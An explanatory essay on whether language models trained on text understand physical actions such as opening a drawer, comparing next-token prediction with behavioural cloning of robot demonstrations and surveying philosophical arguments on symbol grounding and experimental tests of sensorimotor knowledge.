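# Can models trained on text understand action, and what does training on behaviour add?

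## What the question asks, and how the two kinds of model are trained

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next in a text. These models answer questions, write programs and explain how to mend a cupboard. Text-trained models learn from written language alone, with no images, sensor readings or motor commands. Researchers disagree about whether such models can understand what it is to open, push or avoid something. They also disagree about what changes when a model learns from behaviour instead. Behaviour-trained models predict or reproduce recorded actions, such as robot movements, mouse clicks or people's choices. The dispute is partly about the philosophy of language and partly about engineering, and it has practical consequences because people direct most of these systems in words.

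### One action in a text corpus and in a robot dataset

In a text corpus, the phrase "open the drawer" appears in novels, assembly manuals and complaints about drawers that stick. Writers mention what the drawer held or why someone wanted it open, but seldom how far it slid, how hard the hand pulled or where the elbow went, because readers already know.

Words make up the smallest part of a robot dataset. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch and some coloured blocks. At each time step, the simulator supplies a colour picture from a fixed camera, a smaller one from a camera on the gripper, depth and touch images, the position and orientation of the hand, the width of the gripper and the angles of seven joints. Each command to the robot is a row of seven numbers. In the version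 that *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024) uses, six numbers give the change in the hand's position and rotation, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper. The robot receives thirty commands a second, so a two-second pull on the drawer takes sixty rows.

Three people produced the data by steering the arm with a virtual-reality headset for about twenty-four hours. Their only guideline was to explore without dropping objects from the table. Mees and colleagues then attached instructions, such as "go open the drawer" and "grasp the handle of the drawer and open it", to only 1% of the recording. A program placed these labels according to how the state of the desk had changed over a stretch of movement. The benchmark scores success in the same way, so any movement that leaves the drawer open counts as opening it. The test instructions are worded slightly differently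 from the training ones. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) lists training instructions to grasp the handle and open the drawer, or to pull the handle, and a test instruction to pull the handle to open the drawer, which reuses nearly every word from training.

The verb "open" covers more than one motion. In *OpenD* (2022), another simulated benchmark, opening a drawer is a pull measured in metres, and opening a cabinet door is a turn measured in degrees. A text corpus uses "open" for both without recording either motion. A robot dataset records them as different motions, and only its labels show that they have anything in common.

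Collecting the same kind of record from real robots takes far more time and labour. For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), fifty data collectors took twelve months to gather 76,000 successful demonstrations, about 350 hours in all. Each demonstration includes video from three stereo cameras and readings of the joints and gripper taken fifteen times a second. Crowd workers later added up to three instructions to each. Khazatsky and colleagues point out that such data is hard to scrape from the internet. Text is easier to collect that way, and the language models described in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) had already learned from hundreds of billions of words.

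### What each training objective rewards

A language model reads text as tokens, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes as "short chunks of text often just a few characters long". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, combines these lists, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares that forecast with the token the writer actually used and adjusts the model to make this token more probable in that context. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

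−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t after reading the ones before it. Suppose a passage runs "she pulled the handle and the drawer slid", and the next word is "open". A model that gave "open" a probability of 0.6 incurs a loss of about 0.51 on that word, using natural logarithms. A model that gave it 0.1 incurs about 2.30.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) restates this objective in terms of rewards. The token on the page earns a positive reward and every other token earns zero; the others lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. "Out" therefore earns the same zero here as "upwards", even though "out" would have been just as true of the drawer as the word on the page and "upwards" would have been absurd. Over a whole corpus, "out" earns more reward than "upwards" because writers use it in that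 position far more often. Training pushes the model towards the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in its data, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls the "empirical next-token distribution". Facts about drawers affect the loss only by influencing what people write.

That route has gaps, because people tend to leave out what is obvious, a habit researchers call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard example from work on text, which is that "people murder" is a more likely pair of words than "people breathe". The paper's own evidence comes from image captions. Someone who captions a photograph of a boy throwing a ball does not add that the ball will fall. In LAION, a very large collection of captioned images from the web, the researchers estimate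 that only 0.1% of captions really describe where one thing is relative to another, and 0.2% describe what comes before or after. Larger models and larger collections did not fix the resulting weaknesses. The finding probably applies only partly to prose, because a caption sits beside a picture that shows the rest, whereas a manual has to put more into words. Earlier researchers also reduced the problem in text by compiling large collections of commonsense facts.

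A text-trained model could still learn how drawers work, since keeping track of what is open and what is shut may help it predict sentences that were not in its training data. The loss does not directly reward this tracking, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces it.

Behavioural cloning applies the same procedure to movement. The model is now a policy, a function that takes what an agent observes, and sometimes an instruction, and returns its next action. Training adjusts the policy to output the action that a demonstrator took in the same situation. Written as a loss, the objective in *Long-VLA* (2025) is

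−Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, instruction)

where oₜ is what the robot's cameras and sensors register at step t, aₜ is the demonstrator's command, and π is the probability that the policy gave to that command.

The two formulas resemble each other because they express the same learning rule. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats next-token prediction as an instance of behavioural cloning in which each token is an action. A text-trained model imitates people writing about drawers, while a robot policy imitates people opening them. Anything that training on behaviour adds must therefore come from the data and from what the model receives as input.

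Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers usually build them on models already trained on images and text. *HyperVLA* (2025) trains one with a slightly different loss, the squared difference between the predicted command and the demonstrated one, which again measures only how closely the model matches the demonstrator.

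Neither version of the loss measures whether the drawer opens. A policy that reproduces the pull almost perfectly but lets the handle slip has a low loss, even though the drawer stays shut. Reinforcement learning, which *RL²-VLA* (2026) discusses alongside imitation, has the agent act and adjusts it towards a higher total reward, so the outcome can count directly. Cloning also provides no information about what a different command would have done. Khazatsky and colleagues released roughly 16,000 failed attempts along with their successful ones, but plain cloning doesn't distinguish between the two, so a policy trained on the failures would learn to repeat them. The loss also doesn't require a policy to use the instruction when the camera image alone gives away the task, which *LangForce* (2026) found is often the case.

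### Four senses of understanding an action

People who ask whether a model understands "open the drawer" may be asking whether the model's words refer to the action, whether it can predict the action's effects, whether it can tell when the action is possible, or whether it can perform the action. Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

Reference is the most philosophical of them. It concerns grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the puzzle of how a machine's symbols could mean anything apart from the meaning human readers give them. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding that writers tend to conflate, and add that a model with grounded states might still fall well short of understanding. Test scores are only indirect evidence about reference,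 because a model may produce the right sentence about a drawer whether or not its word "drawer" connects to any drawer. The question therefore depends mainly on arguments about what makes such a connection and, to a lesser degree, on studies of a model's internal states.

Effects are easier to test. Opening a drawer reveals its contents and blocks whatever stood in front of it, and an examiner can ask about these effects in plain words, so text-trained models can be tested too. A world model is a model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses language models as world models. Given a description of a tabletop and an action, the model estimates the state that will follow.

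The same work gives an example of an affordance, meaning what an object or place allows a given agent to do with it. If a robot's hand is next to a block, the block affords picking up. If the hand is across the room, the same command closes the gripper on nothing, and the affordance is absent even though the block has not changed. Affordances therefore depend on the agent's body and the state of things at that moment, and encyclopaedic knowledge is not enough to determine them. *ADAPT* (2026) deals with cases such as a microwave that already has something in it, where it is sensible to wait. To test this sense of understanding, an examiner has to present particular situations, some of which rule the action out, and see whether the model can tell which ones do.

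Research on automated planning has exact terms for these two abilities. An action's preconditions are the statements that must be true before the action is valid, and its effects are the statements that it makes true or false. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) asks whether language models that plan well can also tell valid actions from invalid ones, which is only worth asking if the abilities can occur separately. *CausGround* (2026) tests the two kinds of knowledge separately and together. Its planner, a small language model in a simulated household, completed 10.7% of tasks when given neither explicitly, 36.0% with preconditions alone, 38.7% with effects alone and 44.0% with both. The combined gain is well below the sum of the separate gains, so the two kinds of knowledge overlap, but each adds something to the other. These gains come from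 stating the knowledge explicitly, so they don't show whether the model lacked it or had it and failed to use it.

A system can show that it is able to do something only by doing it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that knowing how to do something cannot be defined "in terms of 'knowing that'", a passage that *Knowledge as Code* (2026) applies to software. Language models can work out what to do and still not do it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It had to calculate a score for each option from the results so far and then pick the highest. The written reasoning was correct in 89% of cases, but the models often failed to act on it. The task involves no body, so a lack of muscles or sensors cannot explain the failure. Conversely, a cloned policy may be able to open drawers but not to answer a question about them, because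 it can output only rows of numbers.

### Why clean tests are rare

Finding out what text alone provides calls for a model trained only on text, and the leading models of 2026 were trained on more than that. Anthropic states that it trains Claude on "text, images and multimedia" and afterwards by reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video, also followed by reinforcement learning. The training data reviewed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes computer-use environments, where a model learns by operating a computer. According to the same document, Claude outputs only text, so the form of a model's answers does not show what it learned from. When one of these systems correctly predicts what happens to a cup on a drawer that someone jerks open, it may have learned this from photographs, trial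 and error, or prose. Its failures are a little more informative, because they show that text was not enough even when combined with other training, at least for that model and that way of asking.

Behaviour-trained models, in turn, depend partly on text. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes policies that the Toyota Research Institute trained on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. The policies receive instructions through the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and the researchers kept that half frozen. A person wrote one instruction for each of the institute's own episodes, and ChatGPT reworded it five times. When outside data had no label, the team used "do something useful". Even CALVIN supplies its instructions as numbers produced by a model trained on Wikipedia and similar text. The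 word "open" therefore already carries associations from written language when such a robot learns to pull a handle, so the robot's success cannot show what demonstrations provide on their own.

The division also blurs because people can write behaviour down. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains models to navigate buildings by predicting an expert's next move as a token from the model's ordinary vocabulary. Once moves are tokens, behaviour cloning and next-token prediction are the same computation. "Text-trained" describes only the format of the data, and ordinary corpora already include records of action, such as chess games in notation and logs of computer commands.

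Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, came closer than most to a clean comparison. Their agent moves around a simulated grid using six actions, including turning, picking up and opening. It learned by imitating 10,000 demonstrations in which a scripted program followed 108 instructions, such as "go to the red ball". Its word representations started with no information about meaning, so any structure they acquired came from learning to choose actions. The visual part of the network had already been trained on photographs. For each instruction, Milano and Nolfi found the fifteen others that the agent represented most similarly, then did the same for several language models. The agent shared about 70% of these neighbours with three text-trained models, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with 13% for random representations. It shared only 35%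 with BERT, an older text-trained model.

Two very different kinds of training produced partly similar arrangements of the same sentences. The agreement is coarse, since a sentence's nearest neighbour was the same in both models in only about 5% of cases. Some of the agreement may also reflect shared words more than shared meaning, because the 108 instructions are all the combinations of six verb phrases, three objects and six colours. Milano and Nolfi caution that similar structure is not the same as grounding. Their measure compares sentences only with other sentences, so the two models could match closely even if neither model's words had any connection to a ball.

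## The arguments over whether text alone can connect words to the world

Milano and Nolfi compared sentences only with other sentences, so their result leaves open whether either model's word "ball" is connected to actual balls. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about this connection long before language models existed. Most of their arguments begin with an imagined learner who has an endless supply of symbols and nothing else.

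### The dictionary, the room and the octopus

In 1990, Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, described a person who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads only to another string, which leads to more. An adult who already speaks English might eventually manage it, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts, by leaning on English and on a knowledge of how the world works. Someone with no first language would have nothing to lean on, and Harnad thought that version of the task impossible. The argument behind the picture runs as follows:

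- A symbol system handles its symbols purely by their shapes.
- The shapes are arbitrary, so a symbol's shape does not show what it stands for.
- A definition links symbols only to further symbols.
- Any meaning in such a system therefore comes from the people who interpret it, as the meaning of a printed page does.

Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way is almost the whole problem. A finished symbol system connected to a camera would receive endlessly varied images of horses, and would still have to find what horses share and donkeys lack. In Harnad's own proposal, a learner first forms copies of what reaches its eyes and ears, then learns to detect the features that separate one category from another, and only then attaches names to the categories. Once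 it has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, it can learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes".

Harnad was building on the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself following a program's rules by hand, matching incoming Chinese characters to outgoing ones by shape. To a Chinese speaker outside, the replies look like those of another Chinese speaker. Searle does everything the computer does but understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough to understand the language. Critics answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand. Searle replied that if he memorised the rules and left the room, he would be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese.

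Another reply to Searle is that if the computer sat inside a robot with a camera and motors, its symbols would have some connection with the world. Searle answered that the camera's images would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and that some of the symbols he sent out would move the robot's arm without his knowing it. If this answer succeeds, it counts against a robot policy that outputs rows of seven numbers as much as against a chatbot. Harnad accepts Searle's point about programs, but his own proposal depends on sensing being different from running a program. On his account, a horse acts through the eye to cause a response in a learned feature detector, and no rules are applied to arbitrarily shaped symbols along the way.

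The second premise of the dictionary argument doesn't hold for language models. They compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts receive similar vectors, so the numbers are not arbitrary. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this difference but think the problem remains, because the vectors still relate only to other vectors. They call this the vector grounding problem.

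The best-known argument specifically about language models is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the line and answers in place of one of the speakers. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus has only the expressions, and they argue that a learner who sees one side of a relation cannot work out the other. They conclude that the octopus never learns what the messages mean, however well it predicts them.

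Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus could not help if one islander met an angry bear, grabbed some sticks and asked how to make a weapon out of them, because a useful answer depends on knowing which things in the world the words pick out. They tried a similar message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found none of its replies useful. Their second example was a request for help building a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current language models often answer that sort of question plausibly, and they rewrite the story so that the islanders may never notice the octopus.

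Bender and Koller partly anticipated this. They allowed that people may have written enough about bears for a model to find good advice, but held that a model would still fail in some sufficiently unusual situation. Their prediction is then about situations nobody has described, and experiments can test it there. Handling the emergency also takes more than advice, because a reply by telegraph can be right about bears and weapons in general but wrong about these sticks. They may be rotten, and only someone on the island can check.

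The premise that text contains only one side of the relation between words and the world is too strong. Writers usually tell events in the order they happened and put words for related things close together. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from such patterns that the form of a text carries information about what it describes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a mathematical version of the dispute by Merrill and colleagues. A learner can emulate meaning from the assertions in a text if the language is transparent in a strict sense. When one expression can take different values in different contexts, emulation may be impossible to compute. English expressions do vary in this way, but a proof that no learner can emulate meaning in some such languages does not show how much of the meaning of English a model can recover.

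### Borrowed grounding and the capacity to act

Text does describe the world, then, and people put the descriptions there. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue from this that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They set out the argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. H is the set of situations a person with a question may be in, C is what people have written, W is the set of possible states of the world, and Pred(W) is the set of propositions about those states. A person who looks something up follows the route

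H → C → Pred(W)

by consulting a text and interpreting it. A person who asks a language model follows a longer one,

H → C′ → G × C′ → O → Pred(W)

where C′ is text cut into tokens, G is the set of trained models and O is the set of outputs. The final arrow, which turns an output into a claim about the world, is a human reader's act of interpretation. People also have an arrow straight from H to W, which stands for experience, and the model's route never includes it.

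The framework also defines the model as sound in situation h if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), which means that everything a reader takes from its output is something a well-placed person could have drawn from reliable texts. This standard compares the model with human writing, not with the world. Floridi and colleagues count it as a failure when the payments company Klarna's support chatbot gives a customer the working Python code they asked for, because nothing in Klarna's documents supports the answer.

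On this account, people ground their words by perceiving things, handling them, and belonging to a community that can ask them to justify what they say. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow, and others can hold the writer to the claim. Understanding a verb such as "grasp" involves knowing from handling things what it is like to close the fingers round an object, adjust the grip, or be too weak to grasp something heavy. A model does none of this and learns only which words appear near which others. The words in its training text have meaning because of what their writers saw, did and could answer for, so any reference in the model's output derives from those writers.

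The diagram expresses this conclusion precisely but doesn't prove it, because Floridi and colleagues chose to leave the experience arrow off the model's route. They think a robot that learns to handle objects still lacks this arrow, because it processes digital representations of sensor data. But a human brain has no more direct contact with a drawer handle, since it receives only nerve signals from the eyes and skin, so something else must separate the two cases. Floridi and colleagues appeal to experience itself and to membership of a community that holds speakers responsible. They concede that philosophers still dispute whether a richer coupling of sensing and movement could ever be enough, but they say that for present robots, recorded behaviour only enlarges C.

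Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, replied to them in December 2025. He agrees that language models rely on people's grounding but calls the experience arrow "a pale abstraction" of what grounding takes. He argues that a learner has to be able to do things with the objects its words refer to. Alan Turing's test is whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Harnad's stricter version requires a robot that can also pass for a person in everything people can do with the things it talks about.

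On this account, people learn their first words directly, finding out through trial, error and correction how to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. They can then learn other words indirectly, from definitions made of words they already know. Harnad and others have analysed dictionaries as networks of definitions to find the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the rest. That set may contain as few as a thousand words. The dictionary of 1990 would therefore be usable by someone who had already learned such a set directly. A language model has learned no words directly. It can still teach a person a new word, because only the learner needs to understand the words in the definition. Harnad rejects the term "circumvent" and says that the models cheat, by drawing on an enormous record of what grounded people have written.

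The best reply is that people's thoughts can be about things they know only by hearsay. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which few people have ever encountered. On Harnad's theory, however, these people understand what they are told through other words that they learned directly from experience. Research on people born blind gives some support to each side. According to Xie and Alanwar, what blind people learn from language about how animals look agrees with sighted people's knowledge on most dimensions but differs on colour. Language can evidently make up for much missing experience. But people born blind can still touch and hear, so the research does not show what language could do for a learner with no experience at all.

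Harnad's criterion also creates a difficulty for robots trained by behavioural cloning. Such a robot moves things, but during training it only receives recordings of the right action and can't try the wrong one and see what happens. If trial and error grounds words, a cloned policy that reliably opens drawers may still lack grounding for "open", and the case for grounding is stronger for a robot trained by reinforcement learning.

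### Meaning as a place among other meanings

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question the assumption that a word must be linked to an object to have meaning. They defend conceptual role semantics, the view that the meaning of an internal state lies in how it relates to other states. People understand "unicorn" and "justice" without having anything to point at, which gives the view some support. If training on text gives a model's states roughly the roles that human concepts have, the model captures an important part of meaning. The role of "open" would include that a drawer must be shut before anyone can open it, that pulling usually opens it, and that its contents then become visible. These are preconditions and effects, so the theory gives some reason to expect text-trained models to know what actions do.

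Floridi and colleagues object that human concepts get their roles from bodily experience and social practice, and that a model has only traces of these. People may well acquire the roles that way, but that doesn't show that only people can have them.

A second objection is harder to answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3, a large model trained on text, saw a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes and then gave good codes for other names. The model's colour words seem to be arranged much like the colours themselves. But arrangements are easy to match, and indefinitely many networks of ideas are equally coherent, so something else must determine which of them describes the actual world.

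The words "left" and "right" illustrate the problem. Suppose the whole world were mirrored, and "left" there named the side we call right. Nearly every sentence in an ordinary library would still be true. Most people, for example, would still write with the hand they called the right one. Because the relations among the words are the same in both worlds, they cannot determine which side "left" refers to. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this and say that reference is only one part of meaning. However, a robot told to turn left needs that part to turn the correct way.

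### A history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose paper appeared in its final form in February 2026, look for the missing ingredient in a system's past. They borrow from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what an internal state is about by what it is for. A state of a system refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, because a chain of causes connects them.
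2. Evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying this information helped the system to succeed or persist.

The first condition is not enough, because smoke carries information about fire without referring to it. The second condition supplies a function, and with it the possibility of error, which smoke lacks. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts have persisted. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges for a similar reason. In a well-known illusion, these neurons are in error because they respond to the edges of a triangle that nobody has drawn.

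Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Drawers affected the writers, whose sentences then affected the model. A chain through other people is also enough to connect human thoughts to uranium. In their 2026 summary, they acknowledge that models differ substantially from animals because they depend on such chains for everything.

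The second condition is harder to establish, because predicting the next token is a task about text. Their main argument concerns the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If these people prefer accurate answers, success depends on facts outside the text. Suppose they mark down a reply that tells someone to push a drawer to open it. Training will then strengthen whatever internal states distinguish pulling from pushing, because those states carry information about drawers. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when models trained on board-game moves come to track the state of the board.

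They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. A text-trained model can meet both conditions without a body, and a language model that passes commands to a separate robot controller gains no new reference just because the robot moves.

In a more extreme thought experiment from the first version of the paper, implants called sensorigraphs record everything that millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth. A neural network then learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before. It would form rich connections between the word "open" and both the look of a drawer and the effort of pulling one, but it would never have pulled anything itself. Like a language model, it would have learned from traces of people's interactions with the world. The recordings hold far more information about causes and effects than text does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière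 treat this as a difference of degree.

That imaginary network is close to what a behaviour-trained model is. If they are right about it, recorded behaviour gives a model more information, but the model's words already have a real connection to the world without it. On this view, a robot could still learn more from a minute of recorded movement than from a library of manuals.

In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Training in these systems links perception, action and success, so at least some internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that "make the world come out a ...". This is a fair description of a robot that learns from whether it succeeded at a task, such as opening a drawer. It is less accurate for a robot trained only by behavioural cloning,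 where the loss measures how closely its actions match the demonstrator's. In that case, success affects training only because people chose to record demonstrations that worked, so the connection with success again depends on human judgement.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues against the second condition. Teleosemantics became credible through its account of animals such as frogs. A frog goes hungry if its fly detector misfires, so the flies that the detector represents are also what selects it. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing adequate language. Human raters do apply standards drawn from the world, but they apply them to sentences, and only the raters are in contact with the world.

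Selection by a human judge is no obstacle to representing the world, so that half of the objection is the weaker one. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs for centuries by keeping the dogs they approved of, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog's brain represents the shepherd's approval and not the sheep. But the sheep were in front of the dogs the whole time, and Cojocariu is right that nothing similar holds for a model that learned from text. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas no drawer has ever switched a state of the language model on or off. Models that also learn by operating a computer are a partial exception, since they may receive direct feedback when a program they write runs or crashes.

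To show why the missing contact matters, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Their use of "heavy", "outside" and "fresh air" shifts within days because their lives depend on it. The model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on what the settlers write. This prediction is doubtful, because people on Earth have written a great deal about the Martian atmosphere, and the settlers could tell the model where it was. The example does show that the model's stored knowledge doesn't change with its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the model's words refer to nothing, since a map of Earth still represents Earth even on Mars, where it is useless.

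Others object that the two conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment under the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks why the account would not also cover a PID controller, a simple feedback device that keeps an oven or boiler at a set temperature. The controller calculates a correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change, and engineers adjust the weight of each until the device works well. Its internal states carry information about temperature, and the engineers kept the settings because these states guide successful behaviour.

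Coelho Mollo and Millière could consistently accept that the controller refers. Its states would then represent that the oven is too hot or too cold, and could do so wrongly if the sensor failed. They have always denied that reference amounts to understanding or to having a mind. But this reply makes reference a modest achievement, so anyone who hoped that grounding would separate minds from machines will need a stricter condition. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) had already asked what successful reference is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference makes error possible, and when a system is wrong about drawers, people can correct it.

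### What acting might add

Several writers have proposed stricter conditions that involve action, though not always a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent comes to understand causes by changing something and observing the result. The environment must have consistent rules but can be digital. Their example is a language model that has to earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It writes and sells small programs, compares the income from each line of work, and shifts its effort accordingly. They deny that intelligence needs physical intuition, but grant that such intuition may need a body. This concession matters a great deal for an instruction like "open the drawer", which concerns a physical action.

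*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) sets a higher standard for understanding. It argues that vision-language-action models come closer to grounding than language models do, but that they learn from huge datasets in no natural order, whereas a child builds hard concepts on simple ones through its own exploration. The paper defines deep understanding as human-like, so part of its conclusion follows from the definition. Its more useful claim is that learners learn about causes better from experience they generate themselves than from data somebody else collected.

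An example with drawers makes the reason clear. Suppose that people pull gently on drawers that run smoothly and hard on drawers that stick. In a record of their behaviour, hard pulls go with slow drawers. A learner that takes the record at face value may conclude that pulling hard slows a drawer down. In the notation of causal inference, the record gives

P(slow | hard pull)

and a robot deciding what to do needs

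P(slow | do(hard pull))

where "do" means that the agent sets the force itself, whatever the drawer is like. Trying both pulls on the same drawer soon separates the two. Acting is not the only way to find out, however. If the record also notes which drawers stick, a careful learner can compare like with like, and a text may simply state that stuck drawers need a harder pull. Ma and Narayanan's claim that causal understanding requires interaction is therefore too strong as a general rule. Interaction is most valuable where nobody recorded the factor that matters.

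Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has made the best-known case for learning from consequences. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, having a goal means finding some outcomes in the world better than others, and predicting the next token does not aim at any outcome in the world. He also argued that imitation provides no standard for correcting mistakes. A learner that acts can compare what it expected with what it observes and adjust, but a model that has learned to talk like people has no such check while it is in use. Yann LeCun's case for world models also starts from what text leaves out.

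One reply is that people often write about consequences, including what happened when the drawer stuck and they pulled too hard. Learning which actions lead to which results would help a model predict such passages. Sutton's point about goals also applies mainly to the imitation stage, since developers now train leading models by reinforcement learning too, on tasks where an answer can succeed or fail. Patel raised this in the interview, using mathematics problems as an example, and Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

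Sutton's argument also applies to robot policies cloned from demonstrations, because they too learn by imitation, and their loss does not reward getting the drawer open. If Sutton is right, demonstrations should teach a robot a lot about how to move but little about why, unless it also predicts the results of its movements or learns from its own attempts.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether skill is a separate kind of knowledge. Gilbert Ryle argued that it is, with a regress argument. Suppose that doing something intelligently always required first considering a relevant fact. People can consider a fact well or badly, so considering it intelligently would require first considering another fact, and so on without end. Some intelligent action must therefore come from knowing how, without first considering a fact.

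Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson answered in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use a fact without considering it. In an example they took from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using the knowledge that this opens it without putting that knowledge into words, even silently. On their account, to know how to open the door is to know that some particular way of doing it is a way for you to open it. They add that you must think of this way under a "practical mode of presentation". Otherwise a beginner who watched a cyclist and heard that this was a way to ride would already know how to ride. They also argue that knowing how to do something doesn't require being able to do it, since a concert pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

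Stanley and Williamson's view doesn't clearly favour text-trained models, nor does Ryle's clearly count against them. Even if all know-how is knowledge of facts, some of those facts may be available in the practical way only to someone who has done the thing, and critics complain that Stanley and Williamson say too little about what the practical way involves. Their facts are also about the agent, and "This is a way for me to open the drawer" has no clear application to a model without an arm. Ryle's view allows that a cloned policy could know how to open drawers while knowing no facts about them. It also leaves room for know-how in language models, which act by producing text and may be skilled at that.

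### What only evidence can decide

Most participants agree on the facts of how language models learn but disagree about which of those facts amount to reference. No experiment will settle that question of definition. Cojocariu goes further, arguing that no test in language could distinguish a grounded system from an ungrounded one with enough mastery of words. If he is right, no conversation can count as evidence against his view. A lack of grounding also need never affect a conversation, though it could affect what a robot does when a drawer sticks.

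Other premises are factual, such as whether training a particular model keeps internal states because they track drawers. Researchers can look for such a state, change it and see whether the model's answers or movements change with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of what these states are about should help to predict the results. Bender and Koller's position depends on how models handle situations that nobody has written about. Sutton's depends on whether a learner that acts ends up knowing more than one that has read about or watched the same events. Philosophers cannot measure by argument how much people leave out when they write about opening a drawer, or how much of that a model can work out from the rest.

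## Tests of what text-trained models know about actions, objects and bodies

Researchers have used three main methods to test how much a model can work out from text. They compare its ratings of words with people's, ask it which actions are possible, and look inside the network for information about the world.

### Ratings of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models from 2023 to rate about 4,442 English words on 18 scales, and compared the results with ratings that psychologists had already collected from people. Eleven of the scales concern the body. Six measure how much people experience something through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head or torso.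 The other seven scales cover features with no direct tie to a sense or a movement, such as whether a word is good or bad, exciting or concrete. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

At first the models answered that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience". The test therefore measures what a model knows about human experience, and a model could do well by repeating what people have written.

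GPT-4 ranked words from bad to good in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On the scale for hand and arm actions, the correlation was 0.66. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. Each scale gives four cases, one per model, and the table counts those in which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less well.

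| Kind of feature | Scales | Cases with no evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| No direct tie to a sense or movement | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six of the sensory and motor cases.

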